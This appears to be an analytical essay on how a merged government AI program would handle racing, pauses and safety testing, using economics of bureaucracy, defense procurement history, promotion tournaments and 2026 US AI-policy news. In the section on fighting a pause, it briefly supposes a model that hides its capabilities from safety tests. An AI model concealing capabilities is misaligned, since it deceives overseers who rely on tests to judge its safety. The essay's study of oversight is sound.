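Economists have tested Niskanen's theory by looking at how public spending responds to price. A budget-maximizing bureau would never expand past the point where extra output reduces its total budget. Up to that point, the elasticity of demand is at least one, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the average price goes with at least a 1 percent rise in the quantity bought. It is 1.5 in the example with 80 runs. Thomas McGuire (1981) collected 19 elasticity estimates from three earlier studies, and Conybeare reports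 that only six were above one. Most bureaus in those studies therefore seemed to be producing more than a budget-maximizing bureau would.

Most of the studies covered local governments, though. McGuire suggested that sponsors there have more information and more power over budgets than sponsors of federal bureaus may have. A town council can see how often trucks collect the garbage, but a congressional committee would find it much harder to judge whether a secret laboratory needs another 10,000 chips. These results are therefore weak evidence about an AI program.

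In a later test that bears more directly on mergers, Niskanen compared the budgets of federal bureaus over time and found that some merged bureaus got more money than they would have separately. Conybeare, who describes the test, didn't think it was the best one available. A larger budget after a merger is also consistent with slack, and it doesn't show how much the merged bureau produced. Conybeare cites Robert Deacon's study of Los Angeles, which found that local governments that bought services from outside had smaller budgets than those that used their own bureaus.

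Surveys of officials give the theory less support. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending preferences of the federal government's Senior Executive Service with those of the public. The executives wanted less spending than the public in most broad categories, including those their own departments handled. This fits poorly with Niskanen's theory, but an official can favor restraint in a questionnaire and still ask for more money when the budget is due. The survey also covered career managers across the government, and AI researchers who joined a company to build the most capable systems may be more eager for resources.

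*Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991), a chapter in a volume on the budget-maximizing bureaucrat edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, cites Thomas Borcherding's statistical analysis of the growth of government as a whole. Borcherding related that growth to income, wealth and population, and found that public demand explained only about half of it. Ambitious bureaus may account for some of the rest, but so may other factors the analysis left out.

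This evidence doesn't support a general rule that bureaus double their output. The theory is more useful as a warning about particular conditions, such as when a sponsor can't check costs, has no other supplier and badly wants the product. All of these conditions could easily hold for a merged AI program.

### Projects that one funder can't stop

Even a director who eventually learns every cost may keep paying for a bad project. The economist János Kornai observed that socialist states routinely covered their firms' losses, so managers gave little attention to profit. He called this a *soft budget constraint*. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that it can arise without political pressure, simply because one funder has all the money.

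Suppose team B proposes a new kind of model. Research will cost 30 and development 50, with a 60 percent chance of a result worth 150. The expected return is 90, so the director approves. After spending the 80, B reports that it needs 40 more. The director would have refused the project at the start if the total had been 120. But the 80 is already spent, and another 40 now brings an expected return of 90, so the director pays. If B comes back a year later for another 40, with the same prospects, the director will pay again.

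According to *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001), the people running such projects carry on after learning that costs will be too high, because they benefit personally from finishing and expect the funder to rescue them. The director may threaten at the start to cancel any project that goes over budget, but B's managers know that the director will have good reason not to carry out the threat.

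Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing the money between two funders can make the threat believable. The first funder supervises the project, which improves its chance of success. If the extra 40 has to come from a second funder, who can't see how good that supervision was, the second will demand a fixed share of any success. The first funder then gains less from supervising well, so it does less. If this lowers the chance of success from 60 percent to 25, for example, the expected return falls to 37.5, and nobody will put in the extra 40. B's managers can foresee this, so they don't start the project unless they expect to finish within budget.

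A merged program replaces several groups of investors with one funder, so on this theory it would be worse than the companies at cancelling expensive failures. Maskin and Xu add that a government which also cares about jobs has even more reason to keep funding them. They also argue that competition between state-owned firms won't solve the problem if all the money comes from one source. Keeping A, B and C as rival teams would therefore not be enough to solve it.

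But good alternative uses for the money can help. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland in which a bank stops rescuing bad projects when new ones are promising enough. If C can turn the same 40 into an expected 120, the director has a reason to refuse B. Refusing B would make the program more disciplined with money, but it wouldn't slow the frontier, because C would use the chips instead.

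The soft budget constraint is less of an obstacle to a pause than to a cancellation. A director who pauses B for three months of tests still expects the 90, minus whatever the delay costs. But if the tests find a danger, the money already spent makes it harder to abandon the project. Suppose the expected harm is 20. Before any spending, even B's original plan would not have been worth funding, because 90 − 80 − 20 is negative. Once B has spent 80 and asks for 40 more, the director compares 90 with 40 + 20 and continues. Only an expected harm above 50 would now stop the project, whereas anything above 10 would have been enough at the start. A *gate*, a point where a team needs explicit permission to go on, is therefore more likely to stop a dangerous project if it comes before the expensive part.

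Centralized funders often respond to this problem by screening proposals more carefully before projects start. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, call the underlying difficulty "too-late-to stop". Committees and expert reviews reject some bad projects, but they also reject promising ones and delay the rest. A central funder may also run fewer projects in parallel, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

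Early screening of projects could slow a merged AI program considerably, though not evenly. *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that such screening works worst where people know least in advance. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralized economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace, where engineers already understood the basic principles. By the same reasoning, a merged program might do well at training a larger version of a familiar model and badly at finding a new approach. Its committees would slow exploratory research most, whether or not that research was dangerous.

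Some related evidence comes from the drug industry, where Guo found that companies that had more research alliances with small independent firms also invented more new drugs. This fits the idea that separating funders from developers helps with uncertain research, but the best companies may also attract the most partners.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, divided funding stops bad slow projects but also discourages good ones that take a long time to pay off. A single funder would be more willing to wait. In AI, this could benefit a five-year attempt to build an advanced system as much as a five-year study of how to control one.

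### What the extra money buys

Niskanen's model predicts that a team will produce too much of whatever its sponsor pays for, which need not be training runs. If Q is the number of completed safety tests, the same arithmetic gives 80 tests where the director wanted 40. A team can also grow by hiring staff or constructing buildings, and the American nuclear weapons laboratories kept large budgets after their government stopped testing bombs. So a team's desire for a bigger budget speeds up frontier development only if frontier work is the best way to get one.

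A director could use teams' desire for bigger budgets to encourage testing. If teams earned next year's budget by finding faults in their own models, an ambitious manager would want a large testing division. The director would still have to judge the tests, since a team rewarded for the number it runs has a reason to run many easy ones. The director would also need to allocate chips separately from money. Giving B more money for testing but no more computing power for training can let B grow while limiting its frontier work, as long as B can't quietly move its testing chips to training.

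Niskanen's first remedy for oversized bureaus was more competition. He wanted governments to create new bureaus, let existing ones take over each other's work, and stop them from dividing the market among themselves. Miller and Moe agree that rivalry between bureaus generally helps, because competing quotes reveal the true costs. In the example, if the director has announced a demand schedule, rivalry would bring the number of runs down from 44 toward 40, but it makes no difference when a very enthusiastic committee oversees the bureaus.

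For an AI program, this remedy brings back the problem the merger was supposed to solve. The director needs A, B and C to compete to learn what their work costs, but teams competing for the next large run have a reason to skip safety tests. Competition could also lower c, the cost of each run. If c fell from 100 to 80, the director's ideal number of runs would rise from 40 to 48. A well-informed director might then choose to advance the frontier faster.

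The director could try to have the teams compete to complete a fixed number of runs for the least money, with no prize for finishing first. Niskanen also proposed paying a bureau's top staff more when its budget for a given set of outputs was smaller, which would reward thrift even without a competing bureau. Either way, the director would have to include the safety tests in the required work, because otherwise teams could save money most easily by leaving them out.

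## What do struggles among officials do to a "single" authority?

Niskanen's sponsor is one buyer with one set of wishes. But the director of a merged AI program would have to deal with a president, cabinet secretaries, generals, budget officials and members of Congress, and most of them could help or hinder a team. *Bureaucratic politics* is the view that government decisions result from bargaining among officials with different posts and interests. On this view, a director who orders a team to slow down is starting a negotiation.

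### Why the bargaining continues after the decision

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains the events of October 1962 in three ways. In the first, each government acts like one rational person weighing pros and cons. In the second, each government is a collection of large organizations following their routines. In the third, it is a group of officials who push for different policies, and the result may be something none of them wanted. Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, two years later.

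Officials' posts shape what they want. As the National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision-Making* puts it, they "stand where they sit". A general in charge of cyber defense will see an unfinished AI model mainly as a tool that is late, while the head of a testing office will mainly see what could go wrong with it, and both may be sincere.

Bargaining can slow work down. On October 4, 1962, American intelligence officials wanted a U-2 spy plane to photograph western Cuba, where they suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. According to Allison, the Air Force and the CIA then argued over whose pilots should fly, while the State Department pressed for something less risky. Although everybody wanted the photographs, the flight that found the missiles didn't take place until October 14, ten days later.

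Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, showed in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) how officials keep bargaining after a decision. In 1967 the military chiefs and several powerful senators wanted a large system for shooting down Soviet missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted none. President Johnson approved a small system, and McNamara announced that it would protect the country against China. The Army then chose sites near big cities, which kept open the option of building the large system later.

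Halperin also listed ways officials resist an order they dislike. They can ask for it to be reconsidered, delay, obey its wording but not its purpose, go to Congress or go to the press. He thought an organization fights hardest for its *essence*, meaning the mission and abilities that its leading members think it exists for. The Air Force's essence was flying combat aircraft. The essence of a team that came from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be building the best model in the world, and an order to pause a large training run would threaten that.

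### How a team could fight a pause

In 1949, U.S. Navy officials fought a decision by their own superior, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. He had canceled the Navy's new aircraft carrier five days after workers laid its keel, because money was short and the Air Force's B-36 bomber seemed a better way to deliver atomic bombs. A Navy Department aide wrote an anonymous document alleging corruption in the purchase of the B-36, and it reached members of Congress. The House Armed Services Committee investigated and found no corruption. In October, a series of admirals testified to the committee that the B-36 was vulnerable and the strategy behind it unsound. The administration removed the Navy's top officer, Admiral Louis Denfeld, soon after his testimony. But the Korean War began the following June, military budgets rose sharply, and Congress paid for a new class of large carriers.

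A team in a merged AI program could do much the same. Suppose a safety test suggests that team B's new model is hiding what it can do, and the director orders B to pause its large training run for three months. B's leaders think the result is a false alarm.

Officials who oppose a slowdown can start by resisting it inside the program without disobeying. They ask for a written order, which has to define "large training run", and then continue with experiments just below the limit. They also ask for a hearing and continue the run until it takes place.

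Next they talk to another agency, which handles cyber defense and has been counting on B's model to find weaknesses in government networks. The agency's head tells the White House that a three-month delay would leave those networks exposed, which may be true. The president now has opposite advice from two officials, only one of whom works for the director.

A legislative committee then invites B's leader to testify. A member asks whether the pause will help China, and the leader gives an honest opinion without needing to attack the director. The committee can write a deadline for the training run into the next spending bill, or set aside money that only B may use.

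Finally, somebody tells a reporter that officials have halted the country's best AI project over one ambiguous test. The director is at a disadvantage because the complaint is public while the test results are secret. To end the argument, the director settles for a three-week pause and a shorter list of tests. B's staff run the tests, so they still have some influence over what counts as passing.

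People who want more caution can use the same channels. B's own safety testers could take their worries to a committee or a newspaper if the director ignored them. They would probably find fewer allies, though, because far more agencies have a use for a finished model than for a delay.

In a merged program, it might also be fairly easy to pause one team but hard to pause the frontier. If the director stops only B, the rival leaders of A and C may support the decision because they would like B's chips. If the director stops all three teams, all three have a reason to complain together.

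### Several principals and one budget

Teams can appeal in this way because they have *multiple principals*, meaning that several bodies, such as a president and legislative committees, can each fund or direct the same team. Whether this speeds a team up depends on each principal's powers.

A team becomes harder to slow when more principals can fund it, and easier to slow when more principals can block it. Suppose each principal has an 80 percent chance of supporting a pause, independently of the others, and any of them can keep B's run going by paying for it. The pause holds 80 percent of the time with one principal, 51 percent with three and 33 percent with five. Now suppose instead that any principal can block the run, and each has a 20 percent chance of wanting to. The chance that somebody stops it rises from 20 percent with one principal to 49 percent with three and 67 percent with five.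 These numbers are invented, and real officials influence each other, but the contrast is general.

The economist Avinash Dixit showed that when several principals share an agent but care about different tasks, they tend to weaken one another's incentives. For example, a defense committee might reward B for new abilities while a science committee rewarded it for safety tests. Each committee would partly cancel the other's reward, leaving B with less reason to work hard at either task.

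In the United States, nobody controls an entire public budget. The White House budget office cuts and rearranges the agencies' requests before the president proposes a budget. Committees in the House and Senate then authorize programs, and separate appropriations subcommittees provide the money. A merged AI program that drew on the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments would depend on three such subcommittees in each chamber. Congress also divides money by purpose, so a director usually can't spend construction money on salaries without going back to the committees. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel funds has to ask Congress, and must release the money for spending if Congress doesn't agree within 45 days, though the Trump administration disputes those limits.

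Other agencies may also have their own chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. The chips are meant for using existing AI models, but if a director denied B computing power, a friendly agency with a large stock could offer B some. To pace the teams, a director needs control over every large supply of chips the teams could reach, including those in other departments' budgets.

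### What a president can override

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) objected that Allison made presidents look much weaker than they are. A president chooses most of the officials who do the bargaining, decides which of them attend the meetings, and can dismiss them. Agencies get their way mainly on matters the president ignores, and what a president ignores depends on the president's values. Krasner also thought Allison's theory was bad for democracy, since voters can't hold a president responsible for decisions that supposedly come from the bureaucracy.

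Denfeld's removal supports Krasner. If a president truly wanted B to pause, B's leader could lose the job for campaigning against it, and the leaders of A and C would notice. A director without the president's support would be in a much weaker position.

Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often share beliefs that have little to do with their posts. Americans who came to power after the Second World War mostly agreed that they had to contain the Soviet Union, whichever department they worked for. They also considered how voters would react. If everyone around the director thinks the country must beat China, the program may go fast without any struggle between agencies, and reorganizing the agencies wouldn't slow it.

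Twenty years later, in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the theory's logic. They called Allison's work a landmark but concluded that all three models "require substantial reformulation". The bargaining model has so many ingredients, including posts, personalities, deadlines, skill and misunderstanding, that it is hard to say which outcome would contradict it. It also pays little attention to hierarchy, even though a president can give a cabinet secretary orders instead of bargaining as an equal. An organization that follows simple routines may still behave in a sophisticated way, as a chess program does.

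The Cuban crisis itself fits the slogan about posts badly. McNamara ran the Pentagon but favored a blockade over an immediate air strike, while the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, wanted the strike. Steve Smith found a better match between posts and opinions in the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. Edward Rhodes tested a case closer to that of rival AI teams, the competition for money among aviators, submariners and surface officers in the US Navy. If loyalties decided budgets, a submariner who became head of the Navy should have shifted money toward submarines. But Rhodes reported in 1994 that the chief's background explained little about how the Navy divided its money. Hoyt still describes bureaucratic politics as the most elaborate of the very few frameworks available for this kind of decision.

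Better evidence would separate what leaders wanted from what they got. For a merged program, a historian would want a list of every order to slow down, with private records of how much the president and the director cared about each. Krasner's view implies that teams would evade the orders that nobody at the top followed up. Allison's implies that they would also dilute orders the president cared about. A historian would also want to know what happened when officials changed jobs. If a testing chief who demanded long pauses began to oppose them after taking over team B, the job would explain the official's position better than personal conviction would. A few famous crises can't settle this, because both theories can explain a president who appoints ambitious people and then lets them go fast.

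### Why a principal might want rivals

A director can also learn things from an argument between teams that no single team would volunteer. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers relied on the Air Force to judge whether a limited air strike could destroy the missiles in Cuba. Its planners, who had prepared for a much larger attack, gave a discouraging answer. Allison reports that civilian experts who reexamined the question in the second week of the crisis thought a limited strike could work. A competing estimate would have exposed the weak claim sooner. It might also have led to an earlier attack, so better information doesn't always make leaders more cautious.

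In a 1969 article on duplication in government, Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies could protect against failure in the same way as a car's two braking systems, which are unlikely to fail at once. Suppose one testing team misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. Two teams that make independent mistakes would both miss it only 4 percent of the time. But teams that learned their methods in the same place share blind spots. If there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw is of a kind neither team can detect, and each team still misses it 20 percent of the time overall, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time.

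Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, applied a similar idea to the armed forces in *Interservice Competition: The Solution, Not the Problem* (1997). Civilians can rarely judge military claims by themselves, but a general who wants money for bombers will explain what is wrong with aircraft carriers. When the services agree on a common position, their civilian superiors lose that source of criticism. The 1949 hearings support his argument, because Congress heard serious criticism of the B-36 that the Air Force would not have supplied. The anonymous document also shows the danger of relying on rivals, who invent faults as well as find real ones.

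Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) formally models agencies that each decide how hard to work. Two agencies with the same task may each relax and rely on the other. In the testing example, if this raises each team's miss rate from 20 to 45 percent, the two together miss about 20 percent of flaws, the same as one careful team. Ting found that duplication helps most when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's, and helps less when even one agency wants nearly what the principal wants. A second testing team may therefore add little for a director who already has a trustworthy one, but it helps more when all the teams want to go fast.

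Teams race to finish first and win the next large training run, and they expose each other's faults for much the same reason, so a director may find it hard to learn about those faults without the race. The services criticized each other in 1949 because money was at stake. If the director guaranteed every team its chips for three years, B would have less reason to cut its tests, but also less reason to point out C's faults.

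The director could replace the lost motive with a narrower one. B might earn money and recognition for finding real flaws in C's model, and lose some for false alarms, while each team's supply of chips stayed fixed. Competing for that reward wouldn't require B to finish its own model sooner. But B's researchers have to learn how C's model works to examine it properly, and they may pick up techniques that speed up work on their own model. A testing team that builds no frontier models would avoid this problem, though it might have trouble recruiting researchers as good as those it inspects.

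George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, recommended that officials from different parts of the organization argue in front of the leader, with someone responsible for keeping the debate structured and balanced. Without that person, the best-connected side usually gets the most time. In an AI program, that person would have to make sure that the people who want to stop have the same access to computing power, test results and the director as the people who want to continue. Such a debate takes days or weeks and needs no duplicate training runs. A director who instead pays two teams to build the same thing, as the Pentagon did with the Thor and Jupiter missiles, gets information but also creates a race between them.

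### Washington in late 2026

American officials are already fighting over AI, although the companies are still private. In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a center for evaluating AI models under the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department already had one. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) takes its title from how officials described the conflict to the Washington Post. The Commerce center took down a web page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because of what the Post called "sensitivity" at the White House.

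Trump's June executive order on testing new models appears to be the result of bargaining. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, compared with 30 in the final order, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The draft had leaked to Politico on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting the companies' executives.

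The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security jointly in charge of designing the testing framework. They must consult the president's science adviser, the commerce secretary and Cairncross. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, decides which models are advanced enough to count. The whole order depends on funding from Congress.

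Agencies have also disagreed about the same company. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk early in the year, after the company refused some of its demands. But by May the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by September 1, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

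Trump had appointed the officials who were quarreling. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. If the report is right, appointing the officials himself didn't give Trump a team with one view, which counts somewhat against Krasner.

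In October Trump tried to bring the work together under the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

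Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force had no statutory authority and no budget when Trump named its leaders. Ferguson was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force is supposed to work with. In November the White House said Trump had formally established the Force. A president can do that alone, but only Congress can give it money of its own. Clayton's influence therefore depends on Trump's continued interest, much as Krasner would expect.

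The testing center has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it still belongs to the Commerce Department. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

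Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more attention and money. Drezner, in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, found a similar dilemma in agencies founded to promote a cause. Those kept apart from other bureaucracies are more likely to survive but unlikely to change policy much. A merged program would face the same choice about its safety testers. If they worked separately from the development teams, they could keep their standards, but the director could ignore them. Putting them inside the teams would let them influence every training run, though they might gradually adopt the teams' priorities.

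The Pentagon has renamed its AI organization the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in late November that outside experts wanted the office to tell the public more, as it had under its old name.

All these bodies test, buy or oversee private firms' products. None of them runs a merged program or decides how many chips OpenAI may use for its next model, so their quarrels are only indirect evidence of how such a program would work. The quarrels suggest who would demand a say in a merged program. The NSA would want early access, the Treasury would worry about the banks, and Commerce would defend its testing center. These officials now compete for influence over a $10 million office and a voluntary 30-day review, but after a merger they would compete over the training schedule.

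## How do contracts and careers carry a race into one program?

The officials in these quarrels earn the same salary whichever AI model wins, but the pay of the people who build the models often depends on the result. A merged program would need the companies' researchers, and it would probably hire contractors to run its sites. Researchers and contractors could both profit from starting the next big project soon, even if the director would rather wait.

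### Keeping the production line busy

In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth described a pattern in American orders for aircraft and missiles. A factory usually began work on a new large order within about a year of finishing the last one. If the new weapon needed three years of development, the contract came about three years before the old line was due to close. The new weapon was typically a more advanced version of the old one, and the same workforce could build it. Kurth called this pattern the *follow-on imperative*. He thought the government regarded a large production line as a national resource that it had to preserve.

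Lockheed's missile division went from building the Polaris submarine missile to building its successor, Poseidon. Lockheed's factory in Georgia was building the C-141 transport plane when the company won the contract for the much larger C-5A in 1965. General Dynamics was finishing the B-58 bomber in Texas in 1962 when McNamara gave it the F-111, although the officers who judged the competition preferred Boeing's design.

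These cases have other explanations. A company that has just built a submarine missile may be the best choice to build the next one. McNamara said he chose General Dynamics because its Air Force and Navy versions shared more parts. Some companies also lost their production lines. Curtiss-Wright was among the largest American aircraft makers in the Second World War, but it won too few orders afterwards and had stopped building airplanes by the early 1950s. Eugene Gholz used that case in 2000 to challenge theories like Kurth's, which would have predicted a rescue. The follow-on pattern is better evidence that contractors and their allies want follow-on contracts than that they always get them.

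Mergers may strengthen suppliers' position. Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* reports that 51 American defense producers consolidated into five over three decades, and that the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers fell from eight in 1990 to three. A government with three suppliers can't easily let one close. Gholz and Sapolsky argued in 1999 that the mergers had combined companies without closing many of their assembly lines, which members of Congress protected. Putting three AI companies under one owner might likewise leave three sets of data centers, each with a senator who wants to keep it running.

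When team B's large training run ends, B has a huge stock of chips and a few hundred specialists with nothing comparable to do. Its managers would want the next run approved before the current one finished, and it would probably be a bigger version of the same model. Three months of tests between runs would leave the chips and specialists idle just when B most feared losing them.

But if B is sure of its next run, it has no reason to race C for it. Guaranteeing the next run reduces racing but makes a pause harder. The teams race again when there are three of them and the director has money for only two runs.

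Contractors may also be slow for their own reasons. A Hoover Institution analysis of the defense industry argues that companies whose only customer is the government put predictable short-term profits ahead of innovation. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy to Revitalize the Defense Industrial Base for the 21st Century* blames cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the cost of the work plus a profit. In the earlier formula for how far the frontier advances, such contracts would lower progress per unit of effort, while the follow-on habit would reduce the months stopped.

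### What the operator of a government laboratory earns

The US government owns Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of the country's nuclear weapons, but pays a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell to run it. A merged AI program could use the same arrangement. The government covers Sandia's costs, including wages, and pays the operator a fee, part of which can depend on an annual grade. The law forbids a fee that rises automatically with actual spending, so the operator gains nothing extra by overspending on an existing project. But the two sides can negotiate a higher fee when a new project adds work.

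Suppose a laboratory costs $2 billion a year to run and its operator earns a fee of $40 million. A new AI project adds $500 million to the budget and $5 million to the fee. Even $5 million is attractive because the government pays for the chips and buildings, so the operator risks little of its own money. Growth may also help the operator win a contract extension. But if the director can withhold $20 million of the fee for a careless safety test, the operator could lose the equivalent of four years' fees from the new project. The fee is therefore one of the easier incentives for a director to change.

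Some companies run laboratories for reasons other than money. AT&T, for example, ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without a fee. When a laboratory changes operators, most of its scientists stay, so their ambitions can keep a project going whichever company holds the contract.

### Promotion as a contest

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyzed workplaces that pay people according to their rank instead of their output. Two colleagues compete for one promotion. Each one's result is effort plus luck, and the better result wins. Each keeps adding effort until

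cost of the last unit of effort = pay gap × noise term.

The pay gap is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. The noise term measures how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are level. It is high when judging is accurate and low when luck decides most contests.

Suppose the first unit of effort costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on, and the noise term is 0.1, so that one more unit adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. Each colleague then puts in 10 units of effort when the gap is 100 and 2 units when it is 20. If the judging becomes more erratic and the noise term falls to 0.05, each puts in only 5 units for a gap of 100.

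Neither colleague gets ahead this way, because both work equally hard and each still wins half the time. At a gap of 100, each can expect to gain 50 over the loser's pay but puts in effort worth 50. At a gap of 20, each can expect to gain 10 for effort worth only 2, so both would be better off with the smaller gap, provided the loser's pay stayed the same.

A contest for promotion encourages careful work rather than racing if the promotion goes to whoever finds the most serious flaws in a model. If it goes to whoever finishes the best model first, a large gap between the prizes for winning and losing encourages people to work faster and skip tests. A director who sets the prizes can narrow the gap, for example by paying the leaders of all three teams nearly the same whichever model wins.

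Lazear and Rosen also found that handicaps, like those in golf, can let people of different ability compete efficiently. A director who wants less racing should be wary of handicaps, because giving the weakest team extra chips to even the contest would produce the close race that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

Directors may still want to rank their teams, for a reason Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey give in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*. When an unknown difficulty affects everyone equally, ranking people can work better than judging each one separately. If team B misses its target, the director can't tell whether B was lazy or the problem was hard. If A and C missed theirs too, the problem was probably hard. Frontier AI has many of these shared difficulties, so a director who has given up contests may struggle to judge anyone's work.

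A more serious problem is that the director may not control all the prizes. The table keeps the earlier cost of effort and adds an outside prize of 80, such as a job at a start-up for whoever led the winning run.

| Prizes | Effort |
|---|---|
| Inside gap of 100, no outside prize | 10 |
| Inside gap of 20, no outside prize | 2 |
| Inside gap of 20, outside prize of 80 | 10 |
| No inside gap, outside prize of 80 | 8 |
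| Inside gap of 20, outside prize of 80, but outsiders judge poorly (noise term 0.025) | 4 |

The outside prize cancels the director's whole reform. Even equal pay for everyone in the program would reduce effort only from 10 to 8. The last row shows that secrecy could help, because outsiders can't reliably reward the best work if they can't tell who did it.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

A director who pays a bonus for good results may not get improvements in both capability and safety. In *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why so many employers pay fixed wages instead. They argue that most jobs include several tasks, and a strong reward for one draws effort away from the others. When an employer can measure only one task well, a fixed wage may be better than a bonus for that task.

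In AI, a capability score is available within hours and shows which of two models is ahead. Safety work is harder to score, since a tester who finds nothing may have examined a safe model or missed the flaw. Suppose a researcher on a fixed salary likes variety and splits a 40-hour week equally between raising scores and looking for hidden faults. Moving x hours from safety to capability makes the week more boring, which the researcher minds as much as losing 5x² dollars, so each additional hour is like losing about 10x dollars more. If the researcher is then offered a $100 bonus for each hour's worth of improvement in the score, it becomes worth moving ten hours. Safety work falls from 20 hours to 10, though nobody told the researcher to neglect it. With a $200 bonus, the researcher would do no safety work.

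The director could avoid this by paying fixed salaries, or by giving the two kinds of work to different people and offering a strong bonus only to those whose results are easy to measure. Separate testers would then keep their 20 hours, but the researchers with the bonus would push harder for capability, and somebody else would have to stop them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* also offers an explanation for bureaucratic constraints. If the director can't reward careful testing properly, a rule against starting the next run before the tests are over can take the place of a bonus.

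Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988) that employees whose pay or work depends on a superior's decision will spend time trying to influence it, for instance by polishing their own evidence and withholding evidence that doesn't help them. An organization can discourage this by limiting access to the people who decide, by settling matters in advance, or by making the decision matter less to those who lobby.

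A merger gives teams more reason to lobby. B's leaders now have to persuade many investors and customers, any one of whom can refuse without stopping the whole company. After a merger, a single director could double B's chips or take them all away. Fixing every team's chips for three years would make lobbying pointless for most of that time, but it would also prevent the director from lending a paused team's chips to the others.

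### What AI researchers can win elsewhere

The rewards outside the program are very large. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put that pay at 46 percent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies. OpenAI also scrapped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

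In the summer of 2025, reports circulated that Meta was offering top researchers $100 million to sign, but that figure is uncertain. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) writes in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Altman and an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, both confirmed that Meta was making large offers, while a Meta spokesperson denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. The article argues that buyers base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. This makes a researcher's pay depend directly on rivalry between employers, so a single employer would have much less reason to bid so high.

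Money didn't keep researchers from leaving. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning attributes to People in AI. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but that mostly reflects hiring. Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150 percent, and if that growth took a year, at least 60 percent of the staff had joined within that year. 钟 (2026) reports in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that about 50 researchers and engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta within a year.

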